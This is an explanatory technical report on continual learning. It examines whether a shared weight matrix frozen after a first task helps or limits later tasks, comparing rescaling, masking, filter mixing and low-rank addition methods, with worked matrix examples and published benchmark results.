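# Does a shared weight matrix inherited from a first task help or hinder later tasks in continual learning?

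## The question and how it is measured

Continual learning means training one model on a sequence of tasks without full access to the data from earlier tasks. The model is usually an artificial neural network, which is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of numbers (its weights) and passes the result through a simple non-linear function. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps until errors on the task's examples become rare. A person who learns the piano and then the violin keeps both skills, and often finds the violin easier for having learned the piano, but neural networks are bad at retaining earlier tasks and using them to learn later ones.

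The main failing of neural networks in continual learning is catastrophic forgetting. A network trained on a new task rapidly loses most of what it learned before, because the new training changes the weights the old task relied on. In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues guessed that the many small changes would mostly cancel out in their effect on older tasks. Experiments published in 1989 and 1990 showed that they did not, even after only a little training on new data (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, 2024). The forgetting isn't caused by a lack of capacity, since the same network can learn both tasks when their examples are mixed. To avoid it, companies tend to retrain the whole network on all the data from time to time, which is very expensive.

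Some methods prevent forgetting by training each layer's shared weight matrix, W, on the first task and then freezing it. Each later task trains only a few parameters of its own, usually along with its own head, the final classification layer. In *BatchEnsemble* (Wen, Tran and Ba, 2020), for example, each later task only rescales the rows and columns of W. Training on a later task cannot change the computation for an earlier one, so forgetting is zero by construction. *Progressive Neural Networks* (Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues, 2016) provides the same guarantee by freezing a whole network after each task and adding a new one beside it. *Supermasks in Superposition* (Wortsman, Ramanujan and colleagues, 2020) does so by leaving the shared weights at random values and never training them.

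The drawback is that later tasks must run on weights fitted to a different problem. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that in their method only knowledge from the first task can transfer to the others, so the second task cannot help the third. They also acknowledge that a small adjustment per task may be too little when the tasks differ widely. The base network (all the shared matrices together) may give later tasks useful features or tie them to features they do not need.

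### Features and inductive bias

A feature is a property of the input that a layer's output makes available to the layers above, such as an edge at a certain angle, a patch of red or a striped surface. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, studied features using artificial images, each showing one of ten shapes with one of ten textures and one of ten colours. They trained networks to identify only the shape, only the texture or only the colour. Then they froze each network and fitted a linear classifier to its upper layers to find out which of the three properties the classifier could still identify. Guessing would score 14.3%.

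All three properties could be read well above chance even from an untrained network with random weights, colour most accurately and texture least. Training on one property made it easier to read, unless its accuracy was already at the ceiling. The other two became harder to read than in the untrained network but stayed above chance.

If a network is trained to name colours and then frozen, a second task about colour can reuse nearly all the features it needs, but a second task about shape starts from features that are less useful than those from random weights. The experiment supports that conclusion only for a linear classifier on top of frozen layers, and a method that also adjusts those layers might recover some of the shape information. When Hermann and Lampinen made shape and colour vary together, so that either alone gave the answer, the networks mostly learned colour, and in some layers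 shape became harder to decode than before training. Training on a first task can therefore weaken a feature that was useful for that same task.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) challenges the view, common for some years, that convolutional networks (CNNs, the standard design for images) rely on texture when trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The researchers removed one cue at a time instead of setting cues against each other. A standard network kept 80% of its original accuracy without texture but only 28% with local shape scrambled, while human subjects kept 76% under the same scrambling. Models of everyday photographs relied mostly on shape, medical models on colour, and satellite-image models more on texture. A matrix inherited from everyday photographs would therefore probably suit satellite images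 poorly, although the study measured reliance within each field and not transfer between fields.

An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner favour some solutions over others before it has seen the task's data. A frozen W is a strong inductive bias because it limits a later task to the solutions that the task's few parameters can build from W's features. This limit can reduce the amount of data needed. A learner that attends only to colour may need a dozen pictures to separate ripe tomatoes from green ones, while a learner free to consider every pattern of pixels may rely on the kitchen table in the background instead. But the colour learner can't learn to tell red square buttons from red round ones, however many pictures it sees, because its bias excludes the answer. The freer learner learns to do so with enough data.

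The value of a bias depends on how much data the later task brings. *Rethinking Transfer in Continual Learning* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured this in language models. On one task, accuracy rose from 0.397 with ten labelled examples to 0.588 with 500. Replaying examples from earlier tasks added 0.066 at ten examples, raising accuracy to about what twenty examples would have given on their own. The gain shrank as the task's own data grew, and on some other tasks it turned negative. Because the study replayed examples instead of freezing weights, its results illustrate the dependence on data but provide little evidence about fixed matrices.

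### Forward transfer

Forward transfer is the effect, positive or negative, of earlier learning on a later task, measured against a stated baseline. Negative transfer is forward transfer that makes performance on the later task worse than that baseline. The literature uses "forward transfer" in two senses, which are easy to confuse because both are often abbreviated FWT.

*Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) defined the zero-shot measure of forward transfer. It takes the network's accuracy on each task just before training on that task, subtracts the accuracy of a randomly initialized network, and averages the differences over all tasks from the second onward. When every task has its own head, the result means very little because the new head has not been trained on any examples, so both scores are near chance however good the features beneath it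 are. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato expected no significant positive value when tasks are identified only by number. The measure is still used partly because it takes little computation. *CORA* (2021), a benchmark suite for reinforcement learning agents, adopts a zero-shot version because separate reference runs for each task would double the computation.

In the training-time sense, forward transfer is how well or how fast the network learns a task once training on it begins. *A Comprehensive Survey of Continual Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) defines it as accuracy right after training on the task, minus the accuracy of a randomly initialised network trained only on that task. *Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past* (2020) reports a difference of 6.1 percentage points for its own method on a benchmark of small photographs, and 0.17 for an older method.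 From here on, this report uses "forward transfer" in the training-time sense.

Measuring learning speed requires a different formula. *Continual World* (2021), a robotics benchmark, computes forward transfer as (A − B) / (1 − B), where A is the average success rate over the whole training period and B is the same average for a robot that learns only this task. If B is 0.6 and A is 0.7, forward transfer is 0.25, a quarter of the possible improvement; if A is 0.5, it is −0.25. *Continual Policy Consolidation for Lifelong Robot Learning* (2026) uses the same formula. *Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning* (2026) instead divides the number of passes through the data that a model needed to reach 90% accuracy on its first task by the number it needed on its second. That ratio would exceed 1 without any transfer if the second task were easier. Faster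 learning also doesn't always lead to higher final accuracy. A network on a frozen base may learn quickly, because it has few parameters to set, and then level off below a fresh network that started slowly.

Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Is forgetting less a good inductive bias for forward transfer?*, object to measuring transfer by performance during training. Many methods restrict training on the new task to protect the old ones, so the score mixes the effect of the restriction with the quality of the inherited features. They propose freezing the features, fitting a temporary linear classifier to a few examples per class of the next task, and scoring that classifier. By this measure, methods that forgot less generally transferred better, whereas earlier robotics work had found that many methods reduced forgetting but transferred worse. The objection is fair for networks whose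 weights keep changing. When the shared matrix is frozen, however, the restriction applies to every later task, so the measure should include its effect. The linear classifier also leaves out the small per-task parameters that are meant to compensate for the restriction.

### Three baselines

Suppose a method trains W on a first task, telling cars from boats, and then freezes it. On a later task, telling five kinds of leaf apart, the method reaches 66%. All the figures in the table are invented.

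| What the leaf task runs on | Accuracy | How the 66% looks beside it |
|---|---|---|
| From-scratch baseline: a separate network of the same design, trained only on leaves | 70% | harm, 4 points |
| Random-weight control: the same method, with W left at random values | 58% | help, 8 points |
| The same method with a different first task (flowers) | 72% | harm, 6 points |

The same result can correctly count as help or as harm, depending on the baseline. The from-scratch baseline shows whether the leaf task would have done better alone, but it changes both the content of W and whether W can be trained. The random-weight control separates these two effects. Freezing a random W lowers the score by 12 points (from 70 to 58), and using the W learned from cars and boats instead raises it by 8, which leaves a deficit of 4. The comparison with flowers shows that the content of the first task matters,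 and that with the right first task the method can beat a fresh network.

Each baseline has limitations. If the method's few parameters cannot make good use of random weights, a large win over that control may reflect the method more than the inherited features. Two first tasks can differ in size and difficulty as well as content, and comparing them shows only their relative effect, so both may help or both may harm later tasks.

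In real experiments too, the answer depends on how the old weights are reused and what the result is compared with. Rusu and colleagues trained agents on altered versions of the video game Pong and scored learning speed as a percentage of what a fresh network achieved. A network that kept its weights from one version and retrained only its output layer averaged 35% on the others, which is negative transfer. Their own design, in which a frozen old network feeds a new trainable one, averaged 209%. But when the frozen network had random weights, the average was still 134%. Part of the gain over the fresh network would therefore have come from any extra network, trained or not, so only the difference between 134% and 209% should be credited to inheritance. On a set of Atari games, the random version scored 96%, no better than a fresh network, while the inherited one scored 132%.

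### Test settings and benchmarks

The test setting matters as much as the baseline. In task-incremental learning, the network is told which task each test example belongs to. If it learned cats against dogs and then cows against horses, it might be told that a picture belongs to the second pair, so it only has to choose between cow and horse. In class-incremental learning it isn't told, so it must choose among all four animals and distinguish ones it never saw together in training, such as cats and cows. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) reports that a well-known method that protects important weights scored 76.34% in the task-incremental setting and 8.24% in the class-incremental setting on the same images.

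Methods with per-task parameters fit the task-incremental setting naturally, because the task's identity determines which parameters to load. The method of Wortsman and colleagues can also infer the task from how confident the network is with each task's parameters. The task-incremental setting also gives a cleaner test of inheritance, because a low class-incremental score may come from picking the wrong task even if the features are excellent.

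Two benchmarks recur in this literature. Split-CIFAR100 divides CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images of 32 by 32 pixels in 100 classes, into tasks with separate classes. A common version has 20 tasks of five classes, with 2,500 training images per task, so random guessing gets 20% accuracy. Wen and colleagues built Split-ImageNet by dividing the 1,000 classes of ImageNet into 100 tasks of ten. Its images are larger, each task has far more of them, and random guessing gets 10%. Scores from different papers are often not comparable because the setups differ. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato show the network each image once, while Wen and colleagues show it each image many times. Van de Ven and colleagues split CIFAR-100 into ten tasks of ten classes.

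Both benchmarks usually assign classes to tasks at random from a single collection, so the first task closely resembles the later ones. That favours inheritance, so a good score on either benchmark is weak evidence that inheritance helps when later tasks are of a different kind. A benchmark can also be too easy to show a benefit. *Model Zoo* (2021) sets aside several tests with handwritten digits because separate networks already exceed 99% on them, which leaves almost no room for earlier learning to help.

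Separate networks are a strong baseline. In the task-incremental comparison by van de Ven and colleagues on Split-CIFAR100, small separate networks sharing one parameter budget averaged 76.83% and beat six of the eight continual-learning methods. *Model Zoo* likewise found that existing methods performed worse than isolated networks, and took this as a sign of little or no transfer. But every method in the van de Ven comparison, including the separate networks, used five convolutional layers that had been trained on CIFAR-10, which has similar images but different classes, and then frozen. For every method, freezing those layers worked at least as well as continuing to train them.

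## How later tasks adapt a fixed matrix, and what they cannot reach

Methods that freeze W differ in how later tasks can adapt it. Some rescale W, some delete entries from it, some mix its filters, and some add a small matrix to it. The simplest leave W unchanged and train a new head. The method determines which features a later task can use and how heavily that task depends on the weights learned on the first.

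### Rescaling rows and columns

Wen and colleagues designed BatchEnsemble as an efficient way to run several slightly different networks and average their predictions. The networks share one matrix W per layer, and each network multiplies W entry by entry with its own rank-one matrix. In continual learning, each task, rather than each network, gets its own rank-one matrix.

Take one layer with m inputs and n outputs, so that W has m rows and n columns. Task t owns two vectors, the fast weights: r_t, with one number per input, and s_t, with one number per output. The product r_t s_tᵀ is an m × n table whose entry in row i and column j is the i-th number of r_t times the j-th number of s_t. The task's own matrix is

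W_t = W ∘ (r_t s_tᵀ) = diag(r_t) W diag(s_t)

where ∘ means multiplication entry by entry, and diag(r_t) is a matrix with r_t on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. An entry w of W therefore becomes r·w·s, with the r of its row and the s of its column. The network never has to write W_t out. It multiplies the inputs by r_t, applies W as usual, and multiplies the results by s_t before the non-linear function.

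On task 1, training adjusts W, r_1 and s_1 together. From task 2 onward, W stays fixed and training adjusts only r_t, s_t and a new head. Setting r_t = r_1 and s_t = s_1 recovers the first task's features exactly, so in principle any later task can fit its training data at least as well as a new head on the frozen first-task network could.

BatchEnsemble adds few parameters per task. For the 100 tasks of Split-ImageNet, the network grew from 25 million parameters to 30 million, or about 50,000 per task. BatchEnsemble can also train on all the tasks at once if they arrive together.

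Wen and colleagues acknowledge two limits, the rank-one pattern and the transfer from task 1 only. For the second, they suggest feeding features from earlier tasks into the new one through lateral connections, as Rusu and colleagues did. They report that Split-CIFAR100 and Split-ImageNet did not need such connections, and leave them to future work. This result is reassuring only for benchmarks whose tasks are this similar, where task 3 can gain little from task 2 that it did not already get from task 1.

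### What rescaling cannot change

The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its rows that can be chosen so that none is a combination of the others. "Rank one" describes the pattern r_t s_tᵀ, in which every row is a multiple of one row. W_t itself normally has the same rank as W. *Incidence Theorems and Their Applications* (2012), a mathematical survey, notes that rescaling rows and columns by non-zero numbers preserves both the rank of a matrix and the positions of its zeros. The later task does, however, lose control over certain ratios.

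The smallest case shows this. Let W = [[1, 2], [3, 4]], with one row per input and one column per output unit. Multiply the two diagonal entries, and divide by the product of the other two: (1·4)/(2·3) = 2/3. After rescaling, the same calculation gives

(r₁w₁₁s₁ · r₂w₂₂s₂) / (r₁w₁₂s₂ · r₂w₂₁s₁) = (w₁₁w₂₂) / (w₁₂w₂₁)

because every r and s appears once above the line and once below it. The ratio stays at 2/3 whatever the task does, short of setting a scale to zero and switching off a whole row or column. Now suppose that the later task needs [[2, 3], [4, 5]]. Its ratio is (2·5)/(3·4) = 5/6, so no choice of r and s will produce it. Yet the target is close to W. Adding 1 to every entry gets there, and a matrix of ones has rank one.

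The ratio compares how heavily the two output units weight the second input relative to the first. Unit 1 has weights 1 and 3, so it weights the second input three times as heavily as the first. Unit 2 has weights 2 and 4, so it weights the second input twice as heavily. Rescaling the inputs can turn these factors into 6 and 4, or into 0.3 and 0.2, but unit 1's factor will always be 1.5 times unit 2's. The target needs factors of 2 and 5/3, and the first is only 1.2 times the second, so rescaling can't produce them. A later task can change how much an input matters to all units together and how strongly each unit responds overall, but not how the units differ in the relative weight they give the inputs.

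In a larger matrix the same holds for every choice of two rows and two columns. A layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has 262,144 entries, and BatchEnsemble gives each task 512 + 512 = 1,024 numbers to adjust them with. One of these is redundant, since doubling r_t and halving s_t leaves W_t unchanged. The remaining 1,023 are just enough to set the first row and first column of W_t freely, provided W has no zeros. The ratios, which task 1 fixed and later tasks cannot change, then determine the other 511 × 511 = 261,121 entries. *Generalizing the theory of cooperative inference* (2018), a paper from a different field, proves that these cross-ratios completely determine which matrices lead to the same result under repeated row and column scaling.

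If a later task needs the old features at different strengths, 1,023 numbers may be enough. Performance drops when the task needs units that compare the inputs in a new way. The count alone therefore does not prove that a later task will perform worse.

### Training only a head, or deleting weights

Head-only training leaves W unchanged and trains a linear classifier for the later task on the output of the last frozen layer. With 512 features and five classes, the classifier has 2,560 weights and five offsets. It can weight the old features in new ways, but it can't create new features.

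Mallya, Davis and Lazebnik (2018) measured the loss from this in *Piggyback* and proposed switching off individual weights instead. They started from VGG-16, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. For each new task, they learned a mask M of zeros and ones for each weight matrix W, with the same shape as W. The task then uses W ∘ M, in which each weight either keeps its value or becomes zero. For instance, a mask can turn the weights [0.1, 0.9, −0.5, 1] into [0, 0.9, −0.5, 0].

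Gradient descent can't make small changes to a mask of zeros and ones, so it adjusts a hidden score for each weight instead. Each score starts at 0.01, and the mask is 1 where the score is at least 0.005 and 0 elsewhere, so the later task begins with exactly the inherited network. Training computes the gradient of the error with respect to each mask entry and uses it to update the corresponding score. When a score falls below 0.005, the later task stops using that weight. After training, the method discards the scores and stores only the mask.

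The table gives the percentage error on five new tasks. In the last column, each task has its own complete network, initialized from the ImageNet weights and then trained without restriction.

| New task | Head only | Mask | Fine-tuned separate network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 36.49 | 20.99 | 21.30 |
| Car models | 54.66 | 11.87 | 12.49 |
| Flowers | 20.01 | 7.19 | 7.35 |
| Paintings, by artist | 49.53 | 29.91 | 29.84 |
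| Hand-drawn sketches | 58.53 | 22.70 | 23.54 |

On all five tasks, the frozen features performed much worse than the same weights did after some were deleted. Deleting weights with masks matched full fine-tuning, and Mallya and colleagues suspect that the restriction to deletions helped slightly by preventing overfitting. This comparison does not measure the value of inheritance, because the separate fine-tuned networks also inherited the ImageNet weights.

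Masks matched fine-tuning less closely in deeper networks. With the 50-layer ResNet-50, error on the paintings was 28.67% with the mask and 24.40% with fine-tuning. Part of the gap arose because the masks left the normalization layers, which rescale and shift each channel of a layer's output, at their ImageNet settings. Letting each task train its own normalization lowered the mask's error to 25.92%, so a few scaling and shift parameters can make up for some of what deleting weights cannot do.

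The masks also indicate where the inherited weights did not fit the later tasks. In VGG-16, the flower mask deleted 4.51% of the weights and the painting mask deleted 34.14%. For birds and flowers, which look like ImageNet photographs, the masks kept almost all the weights in the lowest layers and made most of their deletions in higher layers. Paintings required changes in the low layers as well.

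A mask gives a task one on-off choice per weight, or 262,144 choices in the 512 × 512 layer, compared with BatchEnsemble's 1,024 numbers. But each choice can only keep a weight or set it to zero, so a weight of 0.1 can't become 0.2 or −0.1. From W = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] a mask can make 16 matrices, and [[2, 3], [4, 5]] is not among them. Masks can, however, raise a matrix's rank, which BatchEnsemble's rescaling can't. Zeroing the off-diagonal entries of [[1, 1], [1, 1]] raises its rank from one to two, so two units that were identical now respond to different inputs.

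A mask stores one bit per weight, and the weight itself takes 32 bits, so each task adds about 3% to the size of the base network. Nine masks add 28%. Mallya and colleagues report that later tasks cannot help each other, which is also a drawback of BatchEnsemble.

Wortsman and colleagues apply masks to untrained weights. They randomly set every weight in a layer to +c or −c, where c is a constant for that layer, and search for a subset of connections that solves the task. They argue that such a subset exists because a large network contains so many subnetworks that some will perform well by chance. Since the weights are random, the method can store the seed that generates W instead of W itself. For the 100 tasks of Split-ImageNet, the masks took between 65.5 and 195.2 million bytes, depending on how many connections they kept. BatchEnsemble needed 125.0 million bytes, and 100 separate networks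 needed 10,223 million.

In the method of Wortsman and colleagues, later tasks inherit nothing through W, but a new task can start its search from the average of all earlier masks instead of from a random mask. Tasks 2 and 3 can then help task 4, which BatchEnsemble's frozen W doesn't allow, but they only affect where its search starts.

### Mixing old filters into new ones

Deep Adaptation Networks (DAN), the method in *Incremental Learning Through Deep Adaptation* (Rosenfeld and Tsotsos, 2017), make each new filter a weighted sum of all the old filters in the same layer. A convolutional filter is a small block of weights that slides across the image. DAN writes each old filter as a row, which has 256 × 25 = 6,400 weights for a 5 × 5 filter with 256 input channels. It then stacks the layer's rows and multiplies the stack by a square mixing matrix specific to the new task, and each row of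 the result is a new filter. DAN also gives the task new offsets for each layer and trains its final fully connected layers from scratch.

Mixing the old units removes the fixed-ratio limit. In the 2 × 2 example, the old units have weights (1, 3) and (2, 4), and the later task wants (2, 4) and (3, 5). The first is the old unit 2, and the second is twice unit 2 minus unit 1. DAN can produce only filters that are weighted sums of the old ones. A layer with 256 filters of 6,400 weights each spans at most 256 of 6,400 dimensions, so DAN cannot produce most possible filters.

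This freedom requires more parameters. The mixing matrix has one entry for each pair of filters, so with 256 filters it has 65,536 entries, and the added parameters amount to about 4% of that layer's weights. Across a whole network, including the new fully connected layers, Rosenfeld and Tsotsos report that each task typically adds about 13% to the parameter count, or 21% for a version of VGG. At 13%, one base network plus nine adapted tasks would need 2.17 times the parameters of a single network, compared with ten times for separate networks. The saving depends on each filter having many weights. In a 512 × 512 fully connected layer, the mixing matrix would be as large as W, so the later task could just as well train a new W.

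Rosenfeld and Tsotsos also tried a diagonal variant that only scales each old filter, which is half of what BatchEnsemble does. It needed far fewer parameters than full mixing and was less accurate, though still better than head-only training. Of the starting values they compared for the mixing matrix, the identity matrix, which reproduces the base network, worked best. It led to faster learning than a random start and also beat a start computed to imitate a network already trained on the new task.

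### Adding to the matrix

Rescaling, masking and mixing all work on W's own entries, whereas *LoRA* (2021), short for low-rank adaptation, adds a new matrix to W. The task's matrix is W + BA, where W stays frozen, A has r rows, B has r columns, and r is a small number such as 8. A computes r weighted sums of the input and B maps them to the outputs, so the change BA has rank at most r. For the 512 × 512 layer, this change requires storing 1,024 × r numbers. That is 1,024 at rank one, the same as BatchEnsemble, and 8,192 at rank eight, which take as much storage as one mask. As r approaches the full rank of W, the method approaches ordinary training of the whole matrix.

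LoRA can add any matrix up to its rank limit, whatever W contains. Rescaling and masking leave a zero entry of W at zero, but LoRA can change it to any number. However, it cannot make a high-rank change, even one that looks simple. Suppose a later task needs W with its diagonal set to zero. A mask can do this exactly by changing only 512 of the 262,144 entries, but the change has rank 512, so a rank-eight addition cannot come close to it.

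Multiplying and adding reach different targets even when they use the same number of parameters. Singhal, Ponkshe and colleagues (2025), in *ABBA-Adapters*, give a test that tells them apart. To see whether addition can reach a target, subtract W from it and find the rank of the difference. To see whether multiplication can, divide the target by W entry by entry and find the rank of the quotient. With W = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and a budget of rank one:

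| Target | Target minus W | Target divided by W | Which method reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| [[2, 3], [4, 5]] | [[1, 1], [1, 1]], rank 1 | [[2, 3/2], [4/3, 5/4]], rank 2 | LoRA |
| [[2, 4], [9, 12]] | [[1, 2], [6, 8]], rank 2 | [[2, 2], [3, 3]], rank 1 | BatchEnsemble |

The second target is W with its first row doubled and its second row tripled. The ratios within each row stay the same, but adding a rank-one matrix to W can't produce this target.

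The multiplying pattern can also have a higher rank. *Batched Low-Rank Adaptation of Foundation Models* (Wen and Chaudhuri, 2023) replaces BatchEnsemble's r_t s_tᵀ with a product BA of rank r, for use with large language models. Wen and Chaudhuri write that this has the same expressive power as LoRA by construction. The two methods do have the same number of degrees of freedom at a given rank. *ScaLoRA* (2025) notes that an elementwise update of rank r has (m + n − r)r, which for the 512 × 512 layer is 1,023 at rank one and 8,128 at rank eight, and a rank-r addition has the same number. But the table shows that the two methods can reach different sets of matrices.

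In practice, the two-sided multiplying method and LoRA may perform about equally well when W comes from broad training. Wen and Chaudhuri adapted two sizes of a code-writing model to six less common programming languages, and the two methods finished within 1.25 percentage points of each other in all twelve comparisons. A third method, which they call a "rank 0.5 variant" of their own, has only one scaling vector per layer. It did worse than the two-sided method in eleven comparisons and tied in the other. The base model had already been trained on a great deal of code, though, so these adaptations needed no unfamiliar features.

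Singhal and colleagues object to multiplying by W because it ties the update to the old weights, which they expect to hurt on tasks far from the original training. Their own method adds to W the entrywise product of two learned low-rank matrices. The update can reach rank r₁ × r₂ with as many parameters as a LoRA update of rank r₁ + r₂, and neither matrix depends on W after training starts. In a small test, they trained a two-layer network on eight of the ten handwritten digits and then adapted it to the other two. Their method came closer to the best solution than LoRA or HiRA, which multiplies by W. The test does follow a first task with a different one, but moving from eight digits to the remaining two is a mild change.

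With LoRA, later tasks can also reuse what earlier tasks learned in their updates. In *Shared LoRA Subspaces for almost Strict Continual Learning*, Kaushik, Vaidya and colleagues (2026) collect the A and B matrices of earlier tasks and extract the main directions they have in common. A new task then learns only how to combine those directions. On six language tasks, this reduced the trainable parameters per task from 1.2 million to 12,000. The average score was 78.69, against 83.43 for separate LoRA updates, and on paraphrase recognition it was 68.38 against 86.76. Their error bound for the method includes a term for the part of the new task's solution that lies outside the shared directions, and more data on the new task does not shrink that term. DAN has the same limit, but for filters instead of updates. The method reduces the problem by letting new tasks add directions, which is impossible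 with a frozen W.

### Lost power and lost efficiency

A later task may still be able to reach a solution when it cannot reach a particular matrix in one layer, because the network has other layers. Rosenfeld and Tsotsos distinguish two kinds of damage that an unsuitable base network can cause.

The more serious problem is a loss of expressive power. Suppose that every filter in the first layer has non-zero weights only for the green channel of the image. Any sum of such filters also ignores red. If the new task depends on red, DAN fails however much training data it has, because the first layer discards that information. Rescaling and masking also fail, because they can't make a zero weight non-zero, and a new head can't recover the lost information. LoRA could add red-sensitive filters, within the limit set by its rank. Training on ordinary photographs is unlikely to produce such extreme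 filters, but a first task that uses only part of the input could push W partway toward them.

The milder damage is a loss of efficiency, which Rosenfeld and Tsotsos describe as needing more layers to detect a given pattern. Their example is a 3 × 3 patch of grey-scale image that is bright in the four corners and dark elsewhere. One first-layer filter with +1 in the corners and −1 in the other five places would detect it directly. If the first layer instead has nine filters that each copy a single pixel, no information is lost, since any 3 × 3 pattern is a combination of the nine. But if that layer is fixed, the second layer has to assemble the corner detector, which leaves it less capacity for detecting anything else. The network can still learn the later task, but it is in effect shallower.

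Residual connections turn much of the first kind of damage into the second. A layer with a residual connection outputs y = F(x) + x, its own result plus an unchanged copy of its input. If the layer's frozen filters ignore something in x, the copy still carries it upward, and a later layer with suitable filters can pick it up. Rosenfeld and Tsotsos conclude that such a network is probably less sensitive to a poor set of filters in any one layer, though it may still lose efficiency. But the first convolution in a standard residual network has no residual connection, so green-only filters there would still block red permanently.

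*The Expressive Power of Tuning Only the Normalization Layers* (2023) gives a partial theoretical answer to how far depth can make up for a fixed matrix. It considers networks whose random weights stay fixed, and in which a task can choose only the scales and shifts in the normalization layers. These scales and shifts are closely related to BatchEnsemble's vectors. The paper proves that a four-layer network of this type, with width d × r, can exactly reproduce any one-layer network of width d whose weight matrix has rank r. Enough layers and units can therefore overcome the restriction on a single layer, but the network in this proof is much larger than the one it reproduces. To imitate one layer of width 512 and rank 8, it uses four layers of width 4,096.

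The theorem proves only that suitable numbers exist, and gradient descent on a limited number of examples may not find them. It also assumes random weights, which have no structure. *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases* (2024), which studies networks that learn only the constant offsets of their units, calls weights without structure "arguably" the worst case. That is probably true for a later task that resembles the first. For an unrelated task, the structure in an inherited W could be worse than none, as it was for shape in Hermann and Lampinen's colour-trained networks.

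## Trained against random shared weights

A control with random shared weights can test whether the structure W learns from the first task is better than no learned structure. The original BatchEnsemble paper has no such control, but Wortsman and colleagues ran one later in 2020. Their results are the most direct evidence of how useful BatchEnsemble's inherited matrix is.

### BatchEnsemble's own results

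On the 20 tasks of Split-CIFAR100, Wen and colleagues compared BatchEnsemble with progressive neural networks, which add a new network for every task. They used a slightly narrowed ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer residual network, and gave each task its own head. BatchEnsemble reached about the same accuracy, ran four times as fast and needed a fiftieth of the memory.

Progressive networks take too much memory for the 100 tasks of Split-ImageNet, so Wen and colleagues compared BatchEnsemble with a method that adjusts only the batch-normalization parameters of a shared ResNet-50 for each task. BatchEnsemble scored consistently higher, even though they widened the other method's layers to give both methods the same number of parameters. Training a separate ResNet-50 for each task, which served as the upper bound, gave an average of 92.55%, compared with 81.50% for BatchEnsemble.

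Comparing BatchEnsemble with either rival can't show whether inheriting W helps, because both rivals also reuse weights from earlier tasks. The separate networks inherit nothing, but they train all their weights on each task, while BatchEnsemble trains only its fast weights and a head on later tasks. The 11-point gap could therefore come from W's features being fitted to the first ten classes, or from BatchEnsemble training so few weights on those tasks.

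### The control on 20 CIFAR-100 tasks

Wortsman and colleagues also trained BatchEnsemble on a random W as a control, because a random W takes up almost no storage and they wanted a fair comparison with their own supermasks. They trained for 250 passes through the data on each task and averaged the results over five runs with different seeds and different divisions of the classes.

| What each later task trains | W from the first task | Random W |
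|---|---|---|
| Head only | 70.60% | 50.00% |
| Fast weights | 79.75% | 74.96% |
| Supermask | not tested | 77.56% to 89.57% |
| Supermask that starts from the mean of earlier masks | not tested | 79.53% to 91.66% |

Networks trained separately for each task averaged 91.62%.

Inheriting W rather than using a random W raised the score by 20.6 points when each task trained only a head, but by only 4.8 points with fast weights. Fast weights raised the score on random W by 25 points and the score on the inherited W by only 9, so a task could get much of the benefit of inheritance by rescaling a random matrix.

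Some of this shrinkage would happen near any ceiling, since a method at 75% has less to gain than one at 50%. That does not explain all of it, because inheritance also closed a smaller share of the gap between the random-weight score and the separate networks' score, 29% with fast weights compared with 49% with a head only.

Supermasks on random weights did better than BatchEnsemble on inherited ones. The ranges in the table depend on how many connections each mask keeps, which also determines the storage. The smallest set of masks took 0.4 million bytes for all 20 tasks, and the largest took 2.5 million. At 0.5 million bytes, the masks reached 83.62%, nearly 4 points above BatchEnsemble with its inherited W, which took 4.6 million bytes. On these tasks, the freedom to adapt the matrix mattered more than whether it had been trained.

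The 4.8-point figure is less certain than the 20.6-point one. Wortsman and colleagues copied the 79.75% from the BatchEnsemble paper and ran only the random version themselves. For that run they raised the learning rate (the size of each training step) to 0.1, a hundred times their usual value, because it worked better. The two BatchEnsemble scores therefore differ in tuning and code as well as in the content of W. The standard deviations across runs were 1.00 and 0.68 points, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap, but runs with matched tuning and code could produce a larger or smaller one.

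The table also has no result for supermasks on first-task weights, so the win for random weights shows that masks beat fast weights but not whether masks would do better or worse on a trained W. Mallya and colleagues got good results with masks on trained weights, but those weights were trained on all of ImageNet, not on a first task of five classes.

The "separate" networks were not trained from scratch. The body of the network for task 10, for example, had already trained on tasks 1 to 9. The 91.62% therefore also reflects inherited weights, though these stayed free to change. A fresh network trained on only 2,500 images might score lower, which would make BatchEnsemble's shortfall against a from-scratch baseline smaller than the 12 points in these results.

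### Inheriting masks instead of weights

In the last row of the table, W stays random and each new task starts its search from the average of all earlier masks, so connections that more of the earlier tasks kept begin with higher scores. Wortsman and colleagues rescaled the averaged scores to the size of random starting scores, and accuracy fell significantly without this step.

Starting from the average mask added 1.7 to 2.3 points at every storage size. It also sped up learning, as the transfer version did better with 50 passes per later task than the ordinary version did with 100. The best result, 91.66%, matches that of the separate networks while using about a thirty-sixth of their storage.

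Later tasks can therefore benefit from earlier ones without inheriting any trained weights. A poor average mask would only lengthen the new task's training, whereas a poor W limits the task permanently. But the CIFAR-100 tasks are similar, which helps inherited masks as much as inherited weights, and the experiment does not test a sequence of dissimilar tasks.

On Split-ImageNet, supermasks on random weights scored 86.37%, 88.68% and 89.58% at three sizes, against 81.50% for BatchEnsemble. The smallest version used about half of BatchEnsemble's storage. Wortsman and colleagues again took BatchEnsemble's score from the original paper, and they did not run BatchEnsemble on random weights for this benchmark. The result confirms the advantage of masks at a larger scale but does not show whether the inherited W helps.

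### Shuffled and rotated digits

The tasks in PermutedMNIST have much less similar inputs, because each one shuffles the pixels of the same handwritten digits in its own fixed way. Wortsman and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units on up to 250 of these tasks. BatchEnsemble averaged 92.43% accuracy and separate networks averaged 96.67%. In a smaller network, the scores were 88.34% and 94.94%.

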